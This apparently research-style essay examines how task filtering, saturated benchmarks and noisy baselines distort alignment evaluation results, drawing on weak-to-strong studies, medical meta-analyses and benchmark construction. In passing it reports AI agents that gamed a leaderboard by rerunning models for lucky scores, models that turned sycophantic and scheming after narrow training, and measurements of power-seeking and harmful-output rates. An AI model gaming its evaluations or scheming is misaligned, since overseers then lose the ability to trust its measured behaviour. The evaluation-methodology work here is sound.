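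A filter that removes baselines above 90% would miss these cases, because the supervisor scored only 71%. PGR depends on how close the supervisor's score is to the strong ceiling.

A student can also score above the strong ceiling. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a mathematics experiment in which the supervisor scored 11.4%, the strong ceiling was 19.6%, and the best student reached 21.8%, a PGR of 127%. Because the supervisor and the ceiling were only 8.2 points apart, each extra point of accuracy adds about 12 points of PGR.

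Researchers who use PGR therefore have a good reason to leave out some saturated tasks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models on 25 language datasets. On four of them, the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all scored above 0.999 on ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling on those four was less than 0.001, so their PGRs would have been mostly noise. EleutherAI excluded these datasets from its later comparisons of training methods.

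Other researchers avoid small gaps by choosing suitable models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for better ways to train a student from a weak supervisor's labels. The researchers chose their pair of models partly because the gap between them was large. On a test of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods.

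When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the main reason for the small gain was that the model's own preferences gave too weak a signal. The two results are also hard to compare because they are on different scales. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 192% with Le and colleagues' gap of 0.26 points, and 9% with their gap of 5.31 points.

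### Averaging over tasks

The same small denominators also make estimates of headroom closed noisy. On a task with 100 prompts and a baseline score of 98%, one extra correct answer closes half of the headroom, and the possible values range from −4,900% to 100%. Suppose the team in the five-task example scores 100 prompts per task, once with the technique and once without. Even if it knew the headroom exactly, its estimate of headroom closed on the 98% task would be 63%, with a standard error of 82 percentage points.

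Noise is a much better reason to drop saturated tasks from a study that reports headroom closed than from one that reports gains in points. Dropping the 98% task cuts the standard error of the average headroom closed from 18 percentage points to 8. But it raises the standard error of the average gain in points from 2.1 to 2.6, because the task added very little noise and the average now covers fewer tasks.

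Researchers can limit the influence of extreme ratios by combining the tasks differently. The next table compares four ways to combine headroom closed across tasks, using the expected values from the example.

| Tasks kept | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Total gain divided by total headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 38% | 46% | 26% | 22% |
| Without the 98% task | 32% | 33% | 21% | 21% |
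| Without the 2% task | 47% | 53% | 43% | 33% |
| Baselines from 5% to 90% | 42% | 46% | 38% | 33% |

The median limits the effect of outliers, and Burns and colleagues used it to summarize PGR over 22 language tasks. It doesn't protect against filtering, because removing a task at one end of the range shifts the median. Here, dropping the 98% task lowers the median by 13 percentage points, more than twice the fall in the mean.

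The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used, is most sensitive to the smallest values. In the example, removing the 2% task raises the mean from 26% to 43%. A floor-level task can thus make a technique look weak even when its effect in log-odds is the same on every task.

Dividing the total gain by the total headroom weights each task by its room to improve. The 98% task has almost no weight, and dropping it changes the result only from 21.6% to 21.2%. The drawback is that hard tasks dominate the result. The 2% task alone accounts for 98 of the 250 points of headroom.

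Le and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of score can matter. They applied ordinary weak-to-strong training to one pair of Qwen models on six datasets. On average, the student scored 0.2 points below its supervisor. Yet the mean of the six PGRs is roughly +190%, because a gain of 0.82 points on the dataset with the smallest gap counts as about 1,000%. The median PGR is +71%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives about −16%, which has the same sign as the average change in accuracy. A geometric mean can't be used because three of the six PGRs are negative.

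Counting the tasks where a technique helps is a way to avoid ratios, but it ignores the size of each effect. EleutherAI kept 21 datasets and found that an extra training term, which rewards the student for confident predictions, improved results on 16 of them. If the term made no difference, 16 or more improvements would occur only 1.3% of the time. But a test of the average difference gave a probability of 13.5%, and a test based on the ranks of the differences gave 7.9%. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a typical benefit was weak. The four saturated datasets could hardly have changed this, because they left almost no room for either version to beat the other.

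### What happens when saturated tasks stay in

Even if the team keeps every saturated task, the average depends on how many there are. If the team adds five more tasks with baselines of 98% to the original five, the same technique's average gain falls from 10.8 to 6.0 points, while the average headroom closed rises from 38% to 51%. The 6.0-point average is correct for the larger collection, but someone who read it as a measure of the technique's strength would underestimate the technique. In Wang and Li's simulations, score caps also shrank the measured gains until they corrected for the caps with a Tobit model.

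The estimated log-odds effect can also shrink when a team tests a limited number of prompts. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts often add 0.5 to both the number of passes and the number of failures before taking the logarithm. On the 98% task, the true effect is 1, but the average estimate with this correction is about 0.75 for 100 prompts and 0.30 for 25. With 25 prompts, even the untreated model gets a perfect score 60% of the time, and the technique cannot raise the score any further.

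Errors in the answer key make the calculated headroom closed too small if researchers measure headroom against a perfect score, as Chen and colleagues did. Suppose one of the 100 prompts in the 98% task has a wrong answer in the key, so even a perfect model scores 99%. The real headroom is then one point instead of two. A technique that adds 1 to the log-odds on the other prompts still removes about 63% of the real failures, but the calculated headroom closed is only about 32%. The same error in the 50% task would change the result by just one percentage point.

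Education researchers have studied a similar problem in *value-added* models, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' test scores. These models predict each student's score from earlier scores and other information. The teacher's estimated contribution is the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. Teachers of high-achieving students may worry that an easy test cannot measure their students' progress.

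Koedel and Betts (2010, *Value Added to What?*) examined how value-added estimates change as a test's ceiling becomes more severe. The estimates changed little over a wide range of severity, and changed substantially only when conditions approached those of minimum-competency tests, which most students pass easily. A benchmark on which a model already scores 98% is closer to a minimum-competency test than to an ordinary school exam, so the finding that ceilings make little difference may not apply to it.

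Resch and Isenberg's *How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* (2018) addresses the belief that top-scoring students have "no room to grow". That belief leaves out the role of the prediction, since teachers get credit when their students score higher than predicted. Suppose students who score the maximum of 100 one year average 95 the next. A teacher whose top students score 100 again then gets five points of credit, even though their scores have not risen. The ceiling still limits that credit to five points, however much the students have learned.

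An alignment experiment can use the same idea by comparing the model that received the technique with an untreated model measured at the same time. For example, if both models were trained further on unrelated data and the untreated one fell from 98% to 95% while the treated one stayed at 98%, the comparison would show a three-point benefit. But if the untreated model also stayed at 98%, the treated model could score at most two points higher.

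Scores at the low end of the scale may also be informative. *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* (Resch and Isenberg, 2014) found that students in a large urban school district who scored at the floor one year scored at or near the bottom, on average, in other years, so their low scores were not just the result of a bad day. This is some evidence against discarding floor scores as noise, although a model's floor score may reflect a missing capability.

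### Matching the score to the question

A company that wants to know how many more safe answers its users will get needs to average the gains in percentage points, weighting each kind of task by how often it occurs. Suppose 96% of requests resemble the saturated 98% task in the example and 1% resemble each of the other four. The technique then prevents 1.7 failures per 100 requests, far fewer than the 13.2 the company would expect from the average without that task.

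If the company wants to know what share of the remaining failures the technique removes, it needs the headroom-closed score. With the same mix of requests, the model fails 4.4 times per 100 requests without the technique, so preventing 1.7 failures removes 39% of them. This is the total gain divided by the total headroom, with each task weighted by its share of requests. An unweighted mean of the tasks' percentages would count a task with two failures per 100 prompts as much as one with 98.

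Researchers who want to compare a technique's strength on easy and hard tasks can start by measuring its effect in log-odds. If the effect varies across tasks, they should report it by baseline score, since any average would depend on which tasks they kept.

PGR measures how well weak supervision substitutes for correct labels. It is informative when the supervisor is clearly worse than the strong ceiling. When the gap between them is smaller than its standard error, researchers can report the student's gain in points, as Le and colleagues do alongside PGR.

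## Harms and rare failures on tasks that already look solved

A technique can also do harm, though the examples so far have mostly assumed that it helps on every task by varying amounts. Dropping saturated tasks removes the ones where a technique has the most room to cause new failures, since a score of 100% can only fall. Similarly, the tasks where it has the most room to help are lost if those with scores of 0% are dropped.

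Suppose a team tests an AI agent with and without an alignment technique in 20 families of scenarios, such as managing a customer's files or answering email. Without the technique, the agent never fails in 16 of the families and fails 10% of the time in the other four. The technique halves the failure rate in those four but raises it to 1% in the 16.

| Scenario families | Failure rate without the technique | Failure rate with the technique |
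|---|---|---|
| The 4 with failures at baseline | 10% | 5% |
| The 16 without failures at baseline | 0% | 1% |
| All 20 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

If the team drops the 16 families, it will report that the technique halves failures, although the technique removes only a tenth of failures across all 20 families. If the new failure rate in the 16 families were 1.25%, the technique would not reduce failures overall, but the team would still report a drop from 10% to 5%.

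The result also depends on how people use the agent. If the four risky families account for only 5% of real use, the technique raises the overall failure rate from 0.5% to 1.2%. It does more harm than good whenever those families make up less than a sixth of use.

Finding this harm takes a moderate number of runs. With 100 runs per family, about six of the 16 families would show no failures with the technique. But the 16 families together would have about 16 failures in 1,600 runs, compared with none without the technique, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about three times in 100,000.

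### Evidence that a fix can cause new failures

No published alignment experiment seems to show a technique fixing one behavior while causing failures on a previously saturated task. Some results come close. One method in Chen and colleagues' study improved one prompt-injection benchmark and worsened another, but the study had excluded benchmarks that started above 90%. The fast version of GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

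*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that safety training can make a model less safe, and that developers wrongly assume it can do no harm. It cites an earlier result about account deletion, in which a model became less safe after being trained to resist attacks. It also describes a defense that labels some of the model's input as untrusted, which did worse in deployment than no defense.

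The effect of an intervention may also vary with language. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that the effect of safety interventions in groups of AI agents reversed in some of 16 languages. It argues that such interventions move risk from places evaluators watch to places they don't. If so, filtering tasks by baseline score would make the problem worse, because it directs attention to known failures.

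Narrow training can affect unrelated behavior. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also became sycophantic and began to scheme. The experiment gives a reason to test behaviors that an alignment technique was never meant to change, although training a model to write insecure code isn't itself an alignment technique.

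### Medical trials with no events

Medical researchers have long argued about a similar problem in *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of several trials of a treatment. When a side effect is rare, some trials have no cases in either the treatment or the control group. They resemble scenario families in which the agent never fails, with or without the technique. Researchers usually leave these trials out when they report an odds ratio but keep them when they report a difference in risk.

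The *odds ratio* is the odds of an event with the treatment divided by the odds without it. In a trial with no events, that is zero divided by zero. The widely used Mantel–Haenszel method avoids the problem by adding across trials before it divides. For each trial, let a and b be the numbers of patients with and without an event in the treatment group, c and d the same numbers in the control group, and N the total number of patients:

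odds ratio = [sum of (a × d / N)] / [sum of (b × c / N)]

In a trial with no events, a and c are zero, so the trial adds nothing to either sum and leaving it out doesn't change the result. For much the same reason, conditional estimation ignores prompts that both versions of a model pass. The *risk difference*, by contrast, is a weighted average of each trial's difference. A trial with no events has a difference of zero but still has weight, so it pulls the average toward zero.

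The next table applies both measures to the 20 scenario families, with 100 runs per family in each condition.

| Families included | Odds ratio for failure | Difference in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 4 with failures at baseline | 0.47 | −5.0 points |
| All 20, if the other 16 never fail with the technique either | 0.47 | −1.0 point |
| All 20, if the other 16 fail 1% of the time with the technique | 0.89 | −0.2 points |

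Excluding the 16 families leaves the odds ratio unchanged only if they have no failures in either condition. The team can't know that until it has tested the technique on them. A filter based on baseline scores drops them before that test, so the medical argument for ignoring trials with no events doesn't justify the filter.

*Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* (Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene, 2007) reanalyzed three published meta-analyses with and without the trials that had no events. Including these trials moved the estimates toward no effect or left them unchanged. The changes were small for odds ratios, even when the large majority of trials had no events, and larger for risk differences. This is because the weighting favors precise results, and a trial with few events gives a precise estimate of the risk difference but a very imprecise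 odds ratio.

One of the three covered heparin, a blood thinner, after hip surgery. Eight of 245 patients in the treatment group had a non-fatal pulmonary embolism, compared with none of 292 in the control group. The risk difference was statistically significant only when trials with no events were left out. A filter that dropped trials with no events in the control group would have removed every trial in the meta-analysis.

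### The rosiglitazone dispute

The best-known argument over such trials concerns the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Their method ignored trials with no events. HealthDay's *Researchers fault recent meta analysis on rosiglitazone* reported that George Diamond and colleagues criticized the analysis for leaving out relevant trials and not checking whether other methods gave the same result. Diamond's group obtained lower odds ratios with other methods.

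*Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) added 12 trials in which no one had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. Of the resulting 54 trials, 16 had no heart attacks and 31 had no cardiovascular deaths. The risk difference for heart attacks across all 54 was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but other reasonable choices strengthened the case against the drug. When the researchers kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the odds ratios for both heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths were significant. The risk difference for heart attacks in those comparisons was 0.21 percentage points, or one extra heart attack for every 476 patients.

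Böhning, Mylona and Kimber (2015), in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with rare events*, analyzed 56 trials, 15 of which had no heart attacks. The risk ratio, which compares risks rather than odds, was 1.278 with or without those 15 trials, as the arithmetic predicts. When they also dropped the trials with heart attacks in only one group, the ratio fell to 1.210 and was no longer significant. For cardiovascular deaths, the same change moved the ratio from 1.026 (slight harm) to 0.937 (slight protection).

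Their trial-by-trial counts also show what a baseline filter would do, although they did not calculate this. Thirty-five of the 56 trials had no heart attacks in the control group, and in 20 of those at least one patient on rosiglitazone had one. Dropping all 35 removes 24 heart attacks from the rosiglitazone side and none from the control side. The risk ratio falls from 1.28 to 1.13, which is far from statistically significant. Much of this drop may come from selecting trials in which the control group had no heart attacks by chance, so it need not mean that the drug was especially harmful in the removed trials. (The headings for the two groups appear to be swapped in the published data, since the published ratios come out right only if the columns labeled "control" are the patients on rosiglitazone.)

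Later evidence did not settle how large the risk was. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that RECORD, a long trial designed to measure cardiovascular outcomes, found no increased risk of heart attack, and that an independent review for the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed its results. But in Böhning and colleagues' data, RECORD's risk ratio is 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and the ratio of 1.28 from all 56 trials.

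### Do trials with no events contain information about the ratio?

Statisticians still disagree about whether trials with no events should affect an estimated ratio. Some argue from conditional estimation, in which such a trial adds nothing to the estimate. Others reply that the trial's size matters, because if a treatment doubled the risk, a large treatment group with no events would be surprising unless the baseline risk was tiny. Events in similar trials can indicate whether the baseline risk was that low.

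Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, take the second side. They developed a method that doesn't depend on large samples and applied it to 48 rosiglitazone trials. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of cardiovascular death was 0.96 to 3.28 with all the trials and 0.85 to 3.80 without the 25 that had no such deaths. For heart attacks, dropping 10 trials widened the interval only slightly, from 0.98–2.12 to 0.96–2.17. All four intervals include 1, so the extra trials made the estimates more precise without changing the conclusion.

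Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ZIBGLMM*, note that some trials may have no events because their patients were at almost no risk. At an event rate of 1%, a trial of 1,000 people would have no events only about four times in 100,000. Their model estimates what share of trials come from such a low-risk population. In 18,000 simulated meta-analyses, this model and a simpler one that also kept the trials with no events were both less biased than the usual method of dropping those trials. The confidence intervals of the Bayesian versions contained the true value about as often as those of the usual method. The simulated data came from models of the same kind as theirs, which favors their approach.

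They also compared the methods on 1,111 real meta-analyses from the Cochrane database. Switching from the usual method to theirs changed the direction of the effect in 13% of cases and its statistical significance in 11%. Including the dropped trials explains only part of these changes, because the methods also differ in other ways. Even two models that both kept every trial gave different results for direction in 4% of cases and for significance in 5%.

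In other simulations, dropping the trials made little difference. *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses* found only small changes in the odds ratio and concluded that it is "probably better to exclude them". *Network meta‐analysis of rare events using penalized likelihood regression* also found little change with its main method and warned that including such trials in Bayesian models can seriously bias the results.

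Dropping trials doesn't always make an effect look larger, either. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (Mathes, Schulz and Kuss, 2026) simulated meta-analyses with event rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. The standard method used for comparison had the most bias and very low power. The paper also reanalyzed 60 trials of stroke after heart bypass surgery. The standard method dropped 35 trials with no strokes, yet its estimate was closer to no effect than the estimates from the three models that kept them. Since these models also estimate the effect differently, dropping the trials may not explain the difference.

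For alignment researchers, the disagreement matters mainly when they report ratios, since an average in percentage points has to include the families that never fail. Li and colleagues' distinction is useful in both cases. An agent that can't delete files can't fail a file-deletion scenario, whereas one that deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 runs on average may not have failed yet.

### What zero failures still show

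Zero failures put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is known as the *rule of three*. With no failures in the 1,600 baseline runs of the 20-family example, the limit is 0.19% for the average over the 16 families, but 3% for a single family with 100 runs. Both limits assume that the runs are a fair sample of the situations that matter, so 1,600 runs of nearly identical prompts would support a much weaker conclusion.

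Xu, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice*, used the rule to decide when medical researchers can safely drop trials with no events. They added up to three imaginary cases to one group in each such trial and checked whether the combined effect changed direction or crossed the threshold of significance. The conclusion could change in 21.5% of the Cochrane meta-analyses they examined when they added cases to the treatment group, and in 26.6% when they added them to the control group. In the rest, dropping the trials was unlikely to matter. An alignment team could similarly check whether a failure rate just under the upper limit in the task families it wants to drop would reverse its conclusion.

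Success rates that look nearly the same on a test can lead to very different numbers of failures in use.

| Success rate | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of no failures in 100 runs | Chance of no failures in 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 37% | 0.00001% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 99% | 85% |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

A change from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it prevents 9,000 failures in a million uses. In log-odds, it is as large as a change from 50% to 91%. A team would need about 1,100 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from 99% to 99.9%. Even 1,600 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of nearly 1,900 failures in a million uses. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, a team would need about three million runs without a failure.

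### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since nobody can run millions of tests for every technique, some researchers, including Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from smaller samples. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a prompt that produces a safe answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Two prompts with no observed failures can have very different elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest ones.

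Their method estimates the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set and takes the ten highest. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, to predict the maximum in a larger set. In the simplest form of the forecast, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of one in 10⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast exponent is 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or about one in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about one in 60.

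Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast, with smaller errors, how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts.

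When comparing two versions of a model, an error of a factor of ten would hide the effect of a technique that cut the risk by half. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, far short of the billions of requests popular models receive.

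Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

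Some of these may be grading errors. If the automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never led to harm would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. If errors were equally likely for every request, the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about two in 100,000 of those answers on average.

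Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe version, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model would have been to produce it. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt doesn't reliably predict the risk from similar prompts.

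With estimates like these, a team could check whether a technique had raised the chance of harm on a prompt from one in 10,000 to one in 100. In a test with one run per prompt, the model would most likely pass both with and without the technique.

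## Choosing tasks by a noisy score

A task filter uses measured baseline scores, each of which differs by chance from the model's true success rate. A team that keeps low-scoring tasks will keep some that scored low only through bad luck, and these will tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has changed. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a score picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, the effect is more noticeable when measurements are noisy and when researchers follow up only a subgroup chosen by its baseline.

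McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, show how much the cut-off can matter when nobody receives treatment. They twice asked 967 students in New Zealand about their drinking, six months apart, and gave riskier drinking a higher score.

| Students included | Average first score | Average second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.87 | 9.85 | +0.98 |
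| First score of 8 or more | 14.0 | 14.4 | +0.43 |
| 12 or more | 16.8 | 16.6 | −0.22 |
| 16 or more | 20.2 | 19.0 | −1.15 |
| 20 or more | 23.4 | 21.4 | −1.99 |

Drinking rose overall, but a study that enrolled only students with scores of 20 or more would have shown a two-point drop. McCambridge and colleagues point out that the drop is entirely regression to the mean only if nothing else affected light and heavy drinkers differently.

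### A task at 92% with a cut-off at 90%

In an alignment experiment, a team might score the untreated model on every task and keep the tasks where it scores below a cut-off. The team then applies the technique, scores the model again on those tasks, and subtracts the first score from the second. This uses the first score both to choose the tasks and as the baseline. If a task was chosen because bad luck lowered its first score, the same bad luck also inflates the measured improvement.

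Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 92%. The team measures it on 25 fresh samples and keeps the task if the score is below 90%, or at most 22 successes. The team keeps the task 32% of the time, and in those cases the recorded baseline averages 85.6%. If the team then reruns the model without applying any technique, it will score 92% on average, which looks like a gain of 6.4 points, or about 45% of the headroom.

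| True success rate | Samples | Chance that the team keeps the task | Average recorded baseline if kept | Apparent gain with no technique | Apparent headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 90% | 78.6% | 1.4 points | 7% |
| 80% | 200 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 0.0 points | 0% |
| 92% | 25 | 32% | 85.6% | 6.4 points | 45% |
| 92% | 200 | 12% | 88.7% | 3.3 points | 29% |

Taking more samples helps mainly by making the team less likely to include the 92% task. With 1,000 samples, they would include it only about 1% of the time. Whenever they do include it, its recorded baseline must be below 90%, so the apparent gain is more than two points regardless of the sample size.

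A study's overall error depends on how many of its tasks lie near the cut-off. Suppose a team screens 100 tasks, half with a true success rate of 80% and half with 92%. The average apparent gain over the tasks it keeps is 2.8 points with 25 samples per task and 0.4 points with 200. The benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues have about 200 examples on average, so the 25-sample figures don't describe that study's filter.

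### Luck that changes between runs

Scores regress toward the mean on a rerun only if chance varies between runs. Suppose a task has 25 fixed prompts and the model always gives the same answer to each. If it passes 22, it will pass the same 22 on a rerun, with no false gain. But if it has a 92% chance of passing each prompt on each attempt, its expected score is 23, so a score of 22 is partly bad luck and the next score will be higher on average.

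A fixed set of prompts doesn't entirely remove the problem, because further training can change the answers to borderline prompts without making the model better overall. If the team chose prompts that the original model failed, these changes will turn more failures into passes than the reverse.

The size of this error in alignment experiments is unknown, since nobody seems to have published a rerun of an untreated model on tasks chosen for its own low scores. The closest measurement, in Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026), compares two versions of a model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Of the 454 analyzed questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Of the 187 that Llama 3 got right at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably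 better on none.

Cacioli attributes these opposite movements to regression toward the middle. Luck in the ten answers probably played only a small part, because scores from one half of the answers agreed closely with scores from the other half (a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). A question near 0% also has little room to fall. The analysis left out questions that both versions always got wrong, so any remaining question that started at 0% must have improved.

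Cacioli also tried a single answer per question, with the models always choosing the most likely next word. Of the 329 questions that appeared to change between versions, 83 showed no reliable change with ten answers per question. This suggests that borderline questions can flip even without random sampling.

### Filtering questions by one attempt

The error is much larger when a team filters individual questions by one attempt at each. In another constructed example, a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 40% chance for each of 200 others. It tries every question once, and the team keeps the ones it fails. On average, the team keeps 40 of the easier questions and 120 of the harder ones, with a recorded baseline of 0%. On a second attempt, the untreated model will answer about 38 of the 40 and 48 of the 120 correctly, for a score of about 54%.

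Some well-known benchmarks use filters of this kind. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models could answer. Models still scored above zero on the finished test, which the paper attributes partly to randomness in the answers and lucky guesses. A score of zero from the screening stage would therefore be a poor baseline for any technique. The problem is smaller when a benchmark tests models released after its data were collected, as were 16 of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026).

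### Test sets built from particular models' mistakes

A test set built from particular models' failures, such as OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, puts those models at a disadvantage. That disadvantage can come from bad luck as well as real weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 language models. They used each model in turn as the *adversary*, using its internal representations to identify and remove easy questions from four datasets. Stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for every model. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries.

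The ranking of the models depended on the choice of adversary, especially when scores were close to chance. A model tested on questions filtered with the same pretrained model usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI, whose questions people had written to fool specific models. RoBERTa-large was the target in two of ANLI's three rounds and scored clearly below chance on those rounds. The researchers had trained their own copy of RoBERTa-large, so its low score can't be due only to luck in the original model's answers.

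Filtering also favored questions that human annotators disagreed on, and some of these may have wrong answer keys. Failures caused by a wrong key recur on every run, so they don't regress to the mean.

More recent benchmarks often use a panel of models to choose tasks. BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of its panel solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score under such a rule, if the benchmark scores the same answers it used to choose the tasks. Suppose a panel has four models and the benchmark keeps a task if fewer than half of them pass it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three passes. The benchmark then keeps the task if A fails it and drops the task if A passes it.

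Li estimated the size of this penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points with a panel of eight and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. On MMLU, the drop was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. If an untreated model had been on the panel and a team compared its old answers with those of a treated version, this penalty would look like a benefit of the technique.

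When Li scored the panel members on a reworded version of the same programming tasks, using answers that had not counted in the vote, about a third of the penalty remained. The other two thirds came from the particular answers that had counted, through luck or trouble with the wording used for the vote. Related models can also be penalized. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models from that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models, than with a more mixed panel.

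These penalties rarely change the order of strong models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and reviewers later removed more. Li compared rankings on the original MMLU questions that survived with rankings on all of them. The order changed for 261 of 2,775 pairs of systems, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of questions. But among systems that scored at least 30% (guessing earns 25%), only 7 of 595 pairs changed, which is no more than chance would produce. Li could confirm individual reversals only after adding systems derived from the eight models. In all 36 confirmed reversals, the system that fell behind came from the Llama 2 family, which included four of the eight models.

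Researchers still build tests this way. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the groups on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest. Comparing these three with other models on the finished benchmark would be unfair to the three, because the tasks were selected for their low scores. Human answers provide a check on difficulty that doesn't depend on the models used for filtering. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) fitted the two-parameter model to answers from both people and models, and found that the models did better than the people on one supposedly adversarial set.

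### The reverse error near the floor

A filter that removes very low scores creates the opposite error. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 8%, mirroring the 92% task, and a team keeps it only if the model scores above 10% on 25 samples. The team keeps the task 32% of the time, when the model has been lucky, and the recorded baseline averages 14.4%. A rerun with no technique then shows an apparent loss of 6.4 points on average.

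If a team discards both very high-scoring and very low-scoring tasks, these errors can cancel when it averages changes in percentage points, but not when it averages the share of headroom closed. The 6.4-point loss is only 7.5% of the headroom above the low baseline, whereas the gain of the same size on the 92% task was 45% of the headroom there.

Selecting tasks that models passed can also favor the models used for the selection. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. This could make those five families look safer than others, although only one specific model, Claude Sonnet 4, was both used as a filter and tested.

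### Picking the best technique

Reporting the best of many techniques also inflates results, but it raises the score with the technique, whereas filtering tasks lowers the baseline. Suppose a team tests 150 techniques on 200 prompts each, and none has any effect on a model that passes 50% of prompts. The best technique will appear to gain about 9 points by luck, even if the team knows the baseline exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection inflates the score of their best method.

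Their AI agents also exploited this kind of luck. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

A second baseline run doesn't correct for picking the luckiest technique. The team also has to test the winning technique again on fresh samples.

### A second baseline run

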